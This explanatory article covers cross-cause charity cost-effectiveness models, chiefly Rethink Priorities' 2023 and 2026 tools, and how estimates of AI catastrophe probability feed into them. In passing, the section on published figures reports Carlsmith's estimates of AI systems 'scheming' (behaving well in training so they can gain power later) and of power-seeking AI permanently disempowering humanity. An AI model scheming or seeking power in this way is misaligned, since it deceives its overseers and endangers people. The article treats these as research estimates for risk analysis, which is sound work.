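# Cross-cause cost-effectiveness models that use AI catastrophe probabilities

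## What the models compare and how they are built

A cross-cause cost-effectiveness model puts charitable projects with very different results on a single scale, so that donors can see where money does the most good. Most of the people who build and use these models belong to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to work out how to help others as much as possible. Work to prevent an AI catastrophe is the hardest to fit onto the scale, because its benefit is the absence of a disaster that might never have happened anyway.

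Marcus Davis writes in *Introducing Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Prioritization Series* that the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, saves a life for $3,000 to $5,000, so a $10,000 donation would save two or three people. In the discussion under Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*, a researcher gives a rate of 10 hens per dollar (range 3.6 to 29) for campaigns that press food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, so the same donation might improve the lives of 100,000 birds. A grant to people who work on AI policy might achieve nothing, or might slightly lower the chance that everybody dies. These outcomes have no common unit, so a donor who splits the $10,000 among them implicitly sets an exchange rate.

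### The vocabulary

A cause area is a broad field of giving. The models cover global health and development, animal welfare, and global catastrophic risk, which includes pandemics, nuclear war and AI.

Health economists measure harm in disability-adjusted life-years, or DALYs. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to death or illness. A child's death at five instead of sixty-five counts as 60 DALYs, and ten years with an illness that takes away a fifth of good health counts as two. To measure benefits to hens in the same unit, a modeller needs a moral weight, which is how much one unit of an animal's benefit counts relative to a reference unit of human benefit.

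Marginal cost-effectiveness is the good done by the next dollar, rather than by the average dollar so far. If a charity has spent $1 million and averted 20,000 DALYs, its average is 20 DALYs per $1,000. If the next $100,000 has to go to remoter villages and averts only 1,000 DALYs, the marginal figure is 10 per $1,000, and that is the one a new donor should care about. Good marginal figures are scarce, so for the hen estimate above, the researchers started from averages of past spending. They took a charity's own count of 2 hens freed per dollar between 2015 and 2024, multiplied it by 6 to 15 to credit the charity with speeding up reforms, and cut the result by 70% on a rough guess that new money does less. They then gave this result equal weight with an outside evaluator's figure of 2 to 44.

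Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A grant with a 1% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 99% chance of saving none has an expected value of 100 lives, twice that of a project certain to save 50. People disagree about whether a donor should therefore prefer the grant.

The average hides the spread of possible results, so modellers use Monte Carlo simulation. They run the model many times, drawing each uncertain input at random from a probability distribution, and look at the full range of results. Rethink Priorities' public simulation tool of 2023 (the 2023 model) draws 150,000 samples. If a campaign has a 30% chance of failing, the 2023 model makes it fail outright in about 30% of the runs instead of reducing every result by 30%. Both methods give the same average, but only the simulation shows a donor who hates wasting money how often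 the money would be wasted.

### The skeleton for AI risk work

For projects that aim to prevent an AI catastrophe, most models are elaborations of one product:

> good done per dollar = (probability of catastrophe × fraction of it removed × value of what is saved) ÷ cost

Every figure for the AI project in this example is invented. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and a $100 million programme removes one thousandth of that risk. The risk falls from 10% to 9.99%, a drop of one basis point (0.01 percentage points). Extinction would take an average of 30 healthy years from each of 8 billion people, or 240 billion healthy life-years in total. Reducing the risk by one basis point therefore saves an expected 24 million healthy life-years, or 240 per $1,000.

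At $4,000 per life and 60 healthy years per child, the nets yield 15 healthy years per $1,000, so the invented AI programme is 16 times better. If the probability of extinction by 2100 is 1% instead of 10%, the programme yields 24 and is still better than the nets. The two are equal at a probability of about 0.6%. If the donor keeps the 10% but thinks the programme removes only one part in a hundred thousand of the risk, it yields 2.4, far less than the nets. Adding a thousand further years of 8 billion people to the value term would multiply every AI figure here by more than thirty.

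A donor's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe is one of three factors in the calculation, and not necessarily the decisive one. Forecasters and AI researchers disagree widely about that probability, but they publish estimates of it. The fraction of the risk that a given grant removes is much harder to observe.

The bare product also omits the chance that a project backfires, raising the risk it was meant to lower, and the chance that some other disaster later kills the people it saved. The 2023 model includes both. In that model, a project changes the yearly risk for only a few decades. In many runs the project scores zero, because no catastrophe was coming or because one comes regardless. In a few, humanity survives for thousands of years because of the project, and in others the project causes human extinction.

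### From a spreadsheet to a fund

In 2016 Michael Dickens published a spreadsheet, which he later turned into a web app, to help him decide where to donate his own money. Users entered an 80% range for each uncertain quantity and a prior (a starting belief about how effective projects of that type tend to be). The model then calculated an adjusted expected value for each project, in multiples of the direct benefit of giving cash to poor households. The adjustment reduced uncertain estimates more than well-supported ones. AI safety research looked about a hundred times better than animal advocacy before the adjustment, but with Dickens's best guesses, the adjusted value of animal advocacy was higher, at roughly 20,000 times the benefit of cash against 10,000 for AI safety research. Dickens also withdrew a claim about a third option, spreading good values among AI researchers, after finding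 an arithmetic error that had put the estimate off by several orders of magnitude.

The 2023 model came out of a Rethink Priorities research series that opens with *Causes and uncertainty*. The series questioned two beliefs common among effective altruists, that donors should maximise expected value and that doing so favours work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss) over everything else. Rethink Priorities pointed out that maximising expected value can always justify accepting a smaller chance of success for a larger prize, which leads towards projects that will almost certainly fail. It also argued that the case for existential risk work depends on several contestable assumptions about the far future. The 2023 model lets people try out those assumptions. Users supply a probability distribution for each input, including the yearly risk of extinction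 in different eras, and the model returns a distribution of DALYs averted, or their equivalent, per $1,000 at the current margin. It also has a module that values research by the spending it might redirect to better projects. Rethink Priorities called the model inadequate for definitive comparisons and intended it to show how a choice of inputs produces a range of results.

Rethink Priorities built its next two tools to help donors turn such estimates into a budget. One of them, the Portfolio Builder, is meant for uncertainty about the projects themselves. The user enters how fast returns fall as each cause receives more money and how much risk is acceptable, and the tool splits the budget among causes.

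The Moral Parliament Tool deals with uncertainty about values. Rethink Priorities describes it as a parliament whose delegates represent worldviews, which are sets of views about who matters, what is good and how much risk to take. The user chooses the delegates, some of 19 hypothetical projects and a rule for reaching a joint decision, and the tool returns a split of funds. An AI project is represented by a "scale", the size of the benefit if it succeeds, and the chances that it succeeds, does nothing or backfires. The probability of AI catastrophe is included in those numbers and not entered separately, so the tool is poorly suited to testing beliefs about AI risk. *Navigating donation dilemmas* explains that Rethink Priorities later made the parliament editable through a spreadsheet, where a user enters worldviews and options of any kind and gets an allocation among those options. Four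 versions came ready-made, including one that compares global health charities and one that divides money among chickens, fish, shrimp and insects.

The 2026 model combines these strands. Rethink Priorities announced it in May 2026, along with the Cross-Cause Fund and the Donor Compass, which both run on it. The model takes estimates of what each of eight existing charitable funds achieves, plus a set of worldviews with a credence (a degree of belief from 0 to 1) attached to each, and produces a percentage of the budget for each fund. It first measures the health funds in life-years, disability averted and income gains, the animal funds in years of suffering averted by species, and the catastrophic-risk funds in expected years of life saved. It applies moral weights only afterwards, so a user can change them without redoing the estimates. The model then allocates the budget in steps of $2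 million, lowering a fund's score each time that fund receives money, and averages over several methods of sharing a budget among worldviews.

AI risk enters the 2026 model in two places. The value of the AI safety fund depends on how much of the total extinction risk the modellers attribute to AI. In the launch version, under a worldview that expected a near-term AI catastrophe, the model also lowered the value of every fund that does not work on AI, because a catastrophe would cut short the benefits of bed nets or hen welfare campaigns. Rethink Priorities warns on the *Cross-Cause Fund* homepage that the split among the catastrophic-risk funds deserves less confidence than the rest, because it rests on very uncertain guesses about how dangerous each threat is.

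The Cross-Cause Fund is a pooled donation fund that allocates money according to the model's results with Rethink Priorities' own inputs. The Donor Compass lets anyone run the model with other inputs, through a four-question quiz or an advanced mode. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* begins with a donor who has $10 million, cares about humans in every period, including the far future, accepts any risk for a higher average outcome, and gives animals no weight.

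The model keeps changing. At launch, it used nine methods of combining worldviews and a year of human life as its base unit. The version in Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* uses six methods and a year lived with disability as its base unit, so scores from the two versions cannot be compared directly.

### Who builds the models, and why

Rethink Priorities has done nearly all of this work. Davis and Peter Wildeford founded it in 2018 because they saw too little rigorous comparison behind charitable giving, and individual donors have paid for the cross-cause research. Funders usually divide money among causes by rough judgement, then look hard for the best projects within each. In the launch announcement, Rethink Priorities estimated that only 2% of effective altruism's prioritization effort in 2025 went into comparing projects across causes. It based this on staff time at ten organisations,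 where about four of some 220 full-time posts were for cross-cause work, more than three of them at Rethink Priorities. The shortage of cross-cause work looks real, but the 2% mostly reflects the size of one team.

The main argument for explicit models is that people who do without them still rely on a model in their heads, and a worse one. As Davis puts it, "Everyone is modeling, even if they think they aren't." A donor who divides money by intuition still uses moral weights, attitudes to risk and guesses about effectiveness, but cannot apply them consistently or show them to anyone else. When the inputs are written down, two people can find the exact number they disagree on and see how the allocation changes if, say, animal welfare counts for twice as much. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* adds that a 1% chance of success and a 0.001% chance feel much the same until someone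 writes them down.

Rethink Priorities argues that explicit models make it harder to fudge a result, since the modeller has to follow the numbers once they are set. But a preferred answer can still enter the model when someone chooses those numbers. For the Moral Parliament Tool, for example, Rethink Priorities chose default scales that gave intuitive rankings of the projects, which is reasonable in a teaching tool but builds those intuitions into the results. An explicit model does let an outsider find such a choice and object to it.

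Rethink Priorities overstates the case for modelling when it suggests that, for donors allocating hundreds of millions of dollars, even a 0.001% improvement could justify spending $1 million on it. On $200 million, a 0.001% improvement is worth $2,000. Covering the $1 million would take a 0.5% improvement, which is still a small gain if causes differ in effectiveness by factors of ten or more. Rethink Priorities is more careful about false precision. It concedes on the same page that many nearby allocations are probably just as defensible, and says that a fund publishes a single split because it has to send each dollar somewhere.

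Rethink Priorities also has ties to the funds it ranks. It declares grants from Longview Philanthropy, the EA Animal Welfare Fund, the Navigation Fund and the large grantmaker Coefficient Giving, and research commissioned by Coefficient Giving and the charity evaluator GiveWell. Organisations on that list run at least six of the eight funds in the launch version. One Rethink Priorities staff member advises the EA Animal Welfare Fund but takes no part in its decisions about Rethink Priorities. Rethink Priorities says it has no part in these organisations' grantmaking and does its own cost-effectiveness analysis of each fund.

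One reader of the launch announcement was less worried about money than about the research team, which the reader argued leaned towards animal welfare and catastrophic risk. The reader thought a project with perhaps hundreds of subjective choices needs people with a mix of prior opinions. Davis answered that no organisation in effective altruism is unbiased on this question, that the team was more varied than its public work suggested, and that critics would do better to name a specific wrong input. The reader maintained that a team's make-up is a fair subject in itself. Both have a point, but a competing model from another group would do more to settle the matter than either argument, and Davis said he wished one existed.

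Webster, in *Cross-Cause Fund*, reports that the fund has made a first distribution of more than $700,000, divided among the funds in the model according to the recommended split. The model computes that split for an assumed budget of $200 million, allocated in steps of $2 million, so the whole first round was smaller than one step. Rethink Priorities explains that each gift counts as part of the giving of one "megadonor", whose later millions would push the best funds into diminishing returns. A donor with only $700,000 and no more expected would probably concentrate it on the few highest-ranked funds.

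## The probability of AI catastrophe as an input

To value an AI project, a cross-cause model needs the probability of a defined event over a defined period. In the 2023 model, the event is human extinction and the period is one year. Very few published estimates take this form. Some concern people losing control of the world, others apply only if certain systems exist, and the end dates run from 2070 to 2120. A donor who copies a well-known figure straight into a model can be wrong by a factor of ten or more because of these mismatches alone.

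### What the published figures measure

The most detailed public estimate is Joseph Carlsmith's. In 2021 he wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* for Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith considered AI systems that can plan, understand their own strategic position and outperform people at tasks that bring power. He gave a probability to each of six claims, assuming each time that the earlier ones were true:

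- It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070: 65%.
- There are strong incentives to build and deploy them: 80%.
- It is much harder to build systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do and still look worth deploying: 40%.
- Some deployed systems seek power in such ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
- This ends in the permanent disempowerment of more or less all of humanity: 40%.
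- That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to 5.1%, which he reported as about 5%. In 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Both estimates are for an event in which people permanently lose control. The last step is the probability that this would be as bad as extinction, and it leaves open how many people would survive.

Because the steps are separate, a reader can update the probability of one and keep the others. Carlsmith's 65% for the first step looks low after five more years of AI progress. A donor who raises it to 95% and changes nothing else gets an overall probability of catastrophe of 7.5%.

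Carlsmith's later report, *Scheming AIs* (2023), gives a probability of about 25% that training a capable, goal-directed AI with ordinary methods produces a "schemer", a system that behaves well in training so that it can gain power afterwards. This is a much earlier step in the chain than catastrophe, since a schemer might be caught or might be too weak to do much harm. Adding the 25% to the 5% would be a mistake, because scheming is one of the ways in which Carlsmith's third and fourth claims could come true.

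The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the chance of an existential catastrophe from "unaligned AI" by 2120 at about 1 in 10. Aird (2020) lists that figure in a public database of risk estimates, alongside others that range from 0.05% to 50%. James Fodor's 0.05% covers only one route to catastrophe over the next hundred years, and he offered it mainly to show how far he disagreed with Ord. Buck Shlegeris's 50% has no end date. Paul Christiano's 10% is instead the share of the future's expected value that humanity loses through failing to align AI, and he called it "kind of a random number". Aird warns that many of these people had seen one another's estimates, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks.

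The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked all participants the same questions. It recruited 89 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 80 experts, mostly on particular risks, and had them debate for months. The superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the domain experts' was 3%. For AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 2.13% and 12%.

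Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which turns Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model, suggests one possible reason. Superforecasters who agree with the experts on many nearer predictions about AI may still distrust any long, abstract argument, because such arguments often fail in ways nobody foresees. That distrust is reasonable, but the experts' figure should also be discounted somewhat, since many of them chose their field because they already thought the danger was large.

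Katja Grace and colleagues conducted the largest survey of AI researchers in late 2023, with 2,778 respondents. Respondents gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 14.4% that AI will cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, within a hundred years. The question combines extinction and disempowerment, which a life-year model has to treat separately.

All of these figures are dated, because the tournament finished before ChatGPT was released and its participants underestimated the AI progress that followed. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's short-range questions and found that, on four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. The superforecasters' median date for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035 and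 the experts' was 2030, but it happened in July 2025. Forecasters who underestimated the speed of AI progress may still be right about its danger, but a low estimate for 2100 has less support if it assumed that powerful systems were decades away. The superforecasters' 0.38% is probably too low for use in late 2026, even by their own reasoning, though it is harder to say how much higher it should be.

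### Turning a forecast into a model input

**From disempowerment to extinction.** The 2023 model counts years of human life, and in the discussion of its launch, Rethink Priorities staff confirmed that it covers extinction and smaller disasters but no fate "as bad as extinction" that people survive. If AI took control and left everyone alive, the model would record no loss. A donor who enters Carlsmith's figure as an extinction probability is therefore assuming that every takeover kills everybody. The conversion is

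> P(extinction) = P(disempowerment) × P(extinction, given disempowerment)

plus any chance that AI kills everyone without taking control first. With 10% for disempowerment and an invented 50% for the second factor, the input is 5%.

The published estimates provide little information about that second factor. The tournament offers a rough parallel. Superforecasters' median probability of extinction was 18% of their median for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, and the experts' ratio was 25%. But that disaster is a different starting event, and a ratio of medians only roughly approximates a conditional probability.

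Some donors would rather leave the figure unconverted, because they think a world under hostile AI control has lost nearly all its value whether or not people are alive in it. That is defensible, but it is a value judgement, and it can outweigh everything else in the estimate. People who agree about what will physically happen can still end up with inputs that differ by a factor of 100. One participant in the same discussion guessed 30% for existential risk from all causes and only about 0.1% for futures in which nobody, human or machine, is left to use the world's resources, so nearly all the risk in that estimate comes from who ends up in charge. Another thought that if humans died out in the next few centuries, it would very probably be because AI or posthuman descendants had taken over with human consent, and gave only a 1% chance that such an extinction would be an existential catastrophe.

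A conditional estimate has to be multiplied by the probability of its condition. Suppose a donor accepts Carlsmith's 25% for scheming, thinks there is a 70% chance that companies build the relevant systems with ordinary training methods, and thinks that schemers, if they exist, have a 20% chance of taking over. The product is 3.5%. Only the 25% is a published figure, and the other two numbers are invented. Usually the published figure covers only one step and the modeller has to guess the rest. Takeovers that involve no scheming need a separate estimate.

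**From cumulative to yearly.** If a risk P builds up over n years at a constant rate, the yearly risk is

> r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

A 5% risk over 45 years equals a constant yearly risk of 0.114%, because the 45th root of 0.95 is 0.99886. Dividing 5% by 45 gives a close approximation, 0.111%, but division becomes less accurate as the risk grows. The astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation even odds of surviving the 97 years then left in the century. Aird converts this into a risk of 0.71% a year, where division would give 0.52%.

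Yearly rates make estimates with different end dates comparable. Carlsmith's original 5% by 2070, counted from 2021, and Ord's 10% by 2120 both come to about 0.105% a year, although Ord's total is twice as large. The tournament's figures for AI extinction come to about 0.005% a year for the superforecasters and 0.04% for the experts.

The formula assumes that the danger is the same every year, which hardly anyone believes about AI. Suppose instead that the whole 5% falls within the next ten years, because the first systems able to take over appear then. The yearly risk is then 0.51% for a decade and zero afterwards. A project whose effects last ten years could affect all 5 percentage points of the risk, compared with only 1.1 under the constant rate. The project is therefore worth more than four times as much, although the cumulative forecast is the same.

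Running the constant rate too far forward causes the opposite problem. At 0.114% a year, humanity has only a 32% chance of lasting a thousand years, but the forecast behind that rate, "5% over 45 years", covers only 45 years. The 2023 model avoids this because users set a separate yearly risk for each era. The 2026 model largely assumes a time of perils, in which risk is unusually high now and falls to a lower level if humanity survives. It therefore needs the length of the dangerous period and the rate that follows it, as well as a figure for the century.

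### What the 2023 and 2026 models use

Rethink Priorities wanted the 2023 model's default values to reflect the best evidence and expert opinion, but it could not get agreement on those values and decided to distance itself from them. In its launch post, it cites no published forecast for any of the default yearly risks. It explains only its general approach, which was to assume that the yearly risk is fairly low even if the risk over a century is high, and that no single project removes a large part of any threat.

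One reader noticed that, at the default settings, a project against natural disasters came out about as cost-effective as the two AI alignment projects. Ord's estimates for the next century, as Aird records them, are about 0.01% for supervolcanoes and 0.0001% for asteroids and comets, against 10% for AI. Rethink Priorities staff replied that, over the default horizon of a thousand years, much of the value of work on natural disasters and pandemics comes from preventing disasters that kill many people without ending the species. The comparison therefore also depends on the probabilities of sub-extinction catastrophes, which someone checking only the extinction figures would miss.

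Another reader objected that most users would keep the default values whatever the disclaimers said, including the users Rethink Priorities most wanted to influence. A staff member called this fair and suggested offering several sets of defaults that reflect different views. That would have been better, because a default value is an estimate even if its makers don't endorse it.

The probability of AI catastrophe is harder to find in the 2026 model because the modellers use it earlier, when they estimate what each fund achieves, and it is not one of the worldview inputs in Rethink Priorities' methodology. The methodology page gives neither the total extinction risk nor AI's share of it, but links to separate tables for the inputs. The public viewer for the fund data doesn't appear to show the probability either. According to Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and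 Cross-Cause Fund*, it displays results per $1 million, by period and risk profile, with the probabilities already multiplied in.

The current version lets users attach a multiplier to each fund. Rethink Priorities intends it to reflect how AI progress might make a fund's work more or less effective, apart from extinction. But a donor who thinks AI risk is twice what the modellers assume can enter 2 for the AI safety fund, which doubles its score, roughly as doubling the probability would. To choose the multiplier this way, the donor has to know the modellers' figure.

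The launch version did have one visible AI number, a 40% cut to the value of all work outside AI. In the discussion under Rethink Priorities' launch announcement, Davis explained that this figure covered both the chance of extinction and the chance that AI transforms the world so much that present methods stop working. He had arrived at it by informally asking several people who work on AI or on comparing causes, some of them at AI companies, and adding his own judgement. He called it an approximation and said he would like to replace it with a formal survey or a structured expert panel. The later version separates the two effects, using multipliers for the transformation and accounting for extinction elsewhere. This is an improvement because a donor may well think that AI will probably disrupt hen welfare campaigns but probably won't cause extinction.

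### Dividing extinction risk among threats

The 2026 model includes separate funds for AI safety, biosecurity and nuclear risk, so it needs an estimate of each threat's share of the total risk. Rethink Priorities warns that small changes in these shares can shift significant parts of the allocation. If a fund removes a fixed fraction of the risk from its own threat, halving the nuclear share halves the value of the nuclear fund.

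Published estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war agree on which risk is largest but not on the order of the other two. The table shows each source's figures for the three risks, rescaled to add up to 100%. Ord's figures are for existential catastrophe by 2120, and the others are for extinction by 2100. The 2008 figures are medians from an informal survey at a conference on global catastrophic risks, which Aird also records.

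| Source | AI | Engineered pandemics | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference survey, 2008 (5%, 2%, 1%) | 62% | 25% | 12% |
| Ord, 2020 (10%, 3%, 0.1%) | 76% | 23% | 1% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 (3%, 1%, 0.55%) | 66% | 22% | 12% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 (0.38%, 0.01%, 0.074%) | 82% | 2% | 16% |

AI's share is the most stable in the table, ranging from 62% to 82% even though the absolute figures for AI differ by a factor of 26. The smaller shares vary much more relative to their size, from 2% to 25% for engineered pandemics and from 1% to 16% for nuclear war.

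The pandemic and nuclear shares of the risk matter a good deal in the 2026 model. For the $10 million donor in Rethink Priorities' worked example, which uses March 2026 data, the biosecurity fund scores 1.12 × 10³¹ and the nuclear fund 1.11 × 10³¹, so a 1% shift in the size of either threat would be enough to reverse their order. The AI fund scores 1.10 × 10³⁰, about a tenth as much. If the modellers' split of the risk roughly matches the table, the size of the threat cannot explain that gap, which must come mostly from how much they think money reduces each risk.

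The categories also overlap. If someone uses an AI system to design a pathogen, the deaths could count as AI risk or as pandemic risk. Ord's 10% is for unaligned AI, so such misuse would presumably fall under his 3% for engineered pandemics. Davis acknowledged that some of the worst AI outcomes involve biology, and suggested that measures such as stockpiling masks might therefore reduce AI risk too. A model that assigns every extinction to only one threat will undervalue such measures, or count their benefit twice if two funds both claim credit for preventing the same deaths.

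The three-way split also leaves out other risks. In 2008 the conference respondents gave molecular nanotechnology weapons a 5% chance of causing extinction by 2100, the same as superintelligent AI. None of the eight funds works on nanotechnology, and few donors would now object to that. But a model that divides all extinction risk among three threats has to count the remaining risk within those three, and Ord's list includes about 2% for other human-made dangers.

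### Single figures and distributions

Each estimate so far has been a single number, but nobody knows whether the right figure for Carlsmith's third step is 40%, 20% or 70%. When a risk is calculated by multiplying the probabilities of several steps, putting a distribution on each probability changes the form of the answer.

Suppose a modeller thinks each of six steps is equally likely to have a probability of 30% or 90%, an average of 60%. Multiplying the six averages gives 4.7%, which is also the average product across all 64 combinations. The median product is only 2.0%, however, and about two thirds of the combinations fall below the average. A product is high only if nearly every step has the higher probability, so most products are small and a few are much larger. The highest is 53%, and the seven highest contribute more than half of the average.

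Bates's *Dissolving AI Risk* focuses on this kind of uncertainty, about the numerical value of an input. The title echoes *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), in which Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord replaced single guesses with ranges when estimating how many alien civilisations exist. They found that the average estimate could be large even with a good chance that humanity is alone. Similarly, the average estimate of AI risk can be alarming even if most plausible input values give a low risk.

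This is useful to know about the world, but it gives a donor who maximises expected value no reason to enter the lower figure. The invented $100 million AI programme yields 240 healthy life-years per $1,000 if the extinction risk is 10%, and 112 when averaged over the 64 combinations. A donor who used the median would get 47, because the median does not reflect how bad the bad cases are, and the programme does most of its good in those cases.

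A reader of the 2023 model's launch post asked why it puts distributions on inputs that are themselves probabilities, when the result reduces to one probability. Rethink Priorities agreed that it does, and said the separate inputs were there for clarity. A single probability is enough when it is multiplied by a fixed stake, but not when the uncertain quantities are related.

Carlsmith's steps are probably correlated. Someone who underestimates how hard it is to align AI is likely to overestimate people's ability to contain a misaligned system. In the example, if the six probabilities are equally likely to be all 30% or all 90%, each still averages 60%, but the average product rises from 4.7% to 27%. The size of the risk may also be correlated with the fraction of it that money can remove. Rethink Priorities staff argued that if alignment is very hard, no amount of money may be enough to solve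 it, and if it is easy, the money is not needed. For example, the risk might be equally likely to be 2%, with a project removing one thousandth of it, or 50%, with the project removing one ten-thousandth. Multiplying the average risk by the average fraction would then overstate the project's average benefit about fourfold.

The 2023 model draws every input independently, which Rethink Priorities lists among its main limitations. A reader separately pointed out that the model also redraws shared inputs for each project, so in a single run one project might be evaluated under a high extinction risk and another under a low one. This doesn't affect the averages, but it makes the comparison look more uncertain than it should, because in reality both projects face the same risk.

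The interactive model in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* lets users set their own probabilities for Carlsmith's six steps or choose those of the AI researchers and philosophers whom Open Philanthropy paid to review his report. The reviewers' median is 9.15%. The model also represents their disagreement by fitting a distribution to their answers on each step. The result implies that about 10% of experts would put the risk above 17% and about 5% above 27%. Some reviewers did not accept the six steps, and their entries are blank.

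That distribution seems to give too little probability to high levels of risk. Two of the roughly ten reviewers, Nate Soares and Daniel Kokotajlo, put the risk above 60%. The likely cause is that the model fits each step separately, which ignores that a reviewer who is pessimistic about one step tends to be pessimistic about the others.

The article also argues that experts disagree so widely that an expected utility calculated from a pooled probability is hard to believe. A donor who maximises expected value still has to pool their estimates, and the result depends on the method. If one expert says 1% and another says 50%, the arithmetic mean is 25.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds, which many forecasters prefer, gives about 9%. The arithmetic mean is right if the donor thinks one of the two experts is correct and cannot tell which. The geometric mean makes more sense if each expert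 has seen part of the evidence.

The gap between median and mean in the surveys is the same problem on a larger scale. In Grace's survey the mean is nearly three times the median. Aird records a 2019 snapshot from the forecasting site Metaculus in which the median chance that no humans are alive in 2100 was 1% and the mean was 8%. A modeller who wants an expected value and treats all respondents as equally likely to be right should use the mean. Surveys attract careless answers and a few people who put 99% on everything, so it is sensible to trim them. But the median is the most extreme form of trimming, and it removes the answers of the worried minority as well as the careless ones.

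## How much risk a dollar removes

Once a donor has chosen a probability of AI catastrophe, the model needs an estimate of how much a given sum of money would reduce it. Effective altruists call this number tractability, though elsewhere the word means roughly how easy it is to make progress on a problem. Nobody has measured this reduction for AI, because nobody can observe the same century both with and without a grant.

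### Relative and absolute reductions

Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and a project removes 1% of that risk. The risk falls from 10% to 9.9%, which is a relative reduction of 1% and an absolute reduction of 10 basis points. If the chance of extinction were only 1%, the same relative reduction would lower it by 1 basis point. The claim that a project "cuts AI risk by 1%" is therefore ambiguous. In the 10% case, a reader who takes it to mean one percentage point would think the project removes 100 basis points of risk instead of 10.

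The relative figure has the advantage that people who disagree about the size of the danger can still share it. A better test for deception in AI systems, for instance, might catch the same share of dangerous systems whether there are many of them or few. The model then multiplies:

> absolute risk reduction = probability of catastrophe × relative risk reduction

A donor can multiply a well-argued probability of catastrophe by a guess at how much of the risk a programme removes. Suppose the donor is confident that the probability is between 5% and 10%, but thinks the programme might remove between a hundred-thousandth and a thousandth of the risk. The absolute reduction is then between 0.005 and 1 basis point, a 200-fold range. Even learning the exact probability would only narrow the range to 100-fold.

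How long the effect lasts also matters. In the 2023 model, Rethink Priorities applies the relative reduction to the yearly risk and assumes that a project changes that risk for a few decades at most. In the earlier example, a 5% risk over 45 years is 0.114% a year. Removing 1% of that yearly risk for 20 years lowers the total risk by a little over 2 basis points, whereas removing 1% of the whole 5% would lower it by 5 basis points.

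### Projects that do nothing or backfire

In each simulation, the 2023 model randomly draws whether a project does nothing, lowers the risk or raises it. A user who looked up the placeholder settings for a very large AI alignment project quoted a 97.3% chance of no effect and, if there was an effect, a 70% chance that it helped and a 30% chance that it backfired. The user interpreted another setting to mean that a backfire would raise the risk by 30% as much as a success would lower it.

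With those settings, the project helps in 1.89% of simulations and backfires in 0.81%. Its average effect is 1.65% of the effect of a success. Without backfires it would be 1.89%, so the possibility of harm reduces the average effect by about 13%. The project would do harm on average only if a backfire were more than 2.3 times as large as a success, or if backfires stayed at the quoted size but more than 77% of the projects that had any effect were harmful. Both thresholds would be lower for a donor who counts harms more heavily than benefits.

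The chance that the project has no effect matters much more. If it were 90% instead of 97.3%, the project would be worth 3.7 times as much, and at 99.7% it would be worth a ninth as much. The 97.3% figure cannot be a measurement, although its decimal place makes it look like one.

In its own account of the model, Rethink Priorities describes the same three outcomes and writes that AI projects have a "nontrivial" chance of raising the risk by default. The account does not give the default numbers, so it supports the structure the user described but not the figures.

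Another user objected that an effect of exactly zero is implausible, since almost any project of this size changes the risk by some tiny amount. One could replace the 97.3% chance of no effect with a 70% chance of a very small benefit and a 30% chance of a very small harm, keeping the same average effect. The objection is fair, but it hardly affects the results, because the model then randomly draws whether a catastrophe happens, and the chance that the project prevented one is the same under both descriptions.

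The simulation is also noisy because effects are rare. When a user ran the model on the AI project, more than 99.6% of the simulations showed no effect, so in a run of 150,000, fewer than 600 would determine the average. Rethink Priorities found that, if the model allowed for a long future, the average for such projects switched between positive and negative from run to run and stabilized only after billions of samples. A negative result from a single run is therefore weak evidence that the project does harm.

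The 2023 model samples the chance that a project will backfire independently of how fast humanity might settle other star systems. Rethink Priorities points out that if projects were more likely to backfire in the futures where humanity would expand fastest, their expected value might be massively negative, because the harms would fall where there was most to lose. It does not claim that this correlation exists.

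### Basis points per billion dollars

To compare projects of different sizes, people divide the absolute risk reduction by the cost to get basis points per billion dollars, or divide the cost by the reduction to get the cost per basis point. The hypothetical $100 million programme that lowered extinction risk by one basis point did so at a rate of 10 basis points per billion dollars.

Nuño Sempere's *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (2026) collects a number of these figures and adds his own. He wrote it for SoGive, a charity evaluator, some years before he published it, so a few of its inputs are old. Several of the figures come from a 2021 Effective Altruism Forum discussion about how many dollars people would trade against a 0.01% chance of existential catastrophe.

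Some of the answers estimate what it costs to reduce risk, and others estimate what the reduction is worth. Sempere illustrates the difference with headphones. He once calculated that a good pair was worth $6,000 to $100,000 to him, but he would not pay that because excellent ones cost less than $500. Similarly, removing a basis point of existential risk may be worth billions of dollars when a donor compares it with saving lives through bed nets. That sum is the most the donor should pay before switching to nets, not an estimate of what removing the basis point would cost.

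| Estimate | Kind of figure | Dollars per basis point | Basis points per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linch (forum answer) | Price, from a feel for the available grants | $100 million to $1 billion | 1 to 10 |
| Khorton (forum answer) | Valuation, from the lives of people now alive | $3.5 billion | 0.3 |
| Open Philanthropy | Valuation, against global health work | $20 billion | 0.05 |
| Sempere, ambitious threshold | Price | $5.4 million | 185 |
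| Sempere, AI safety research | Price (median) | $27 million | 37 |
| Sempere, upper limit | Highest acceptable price | about $3 billion | 0.3 |

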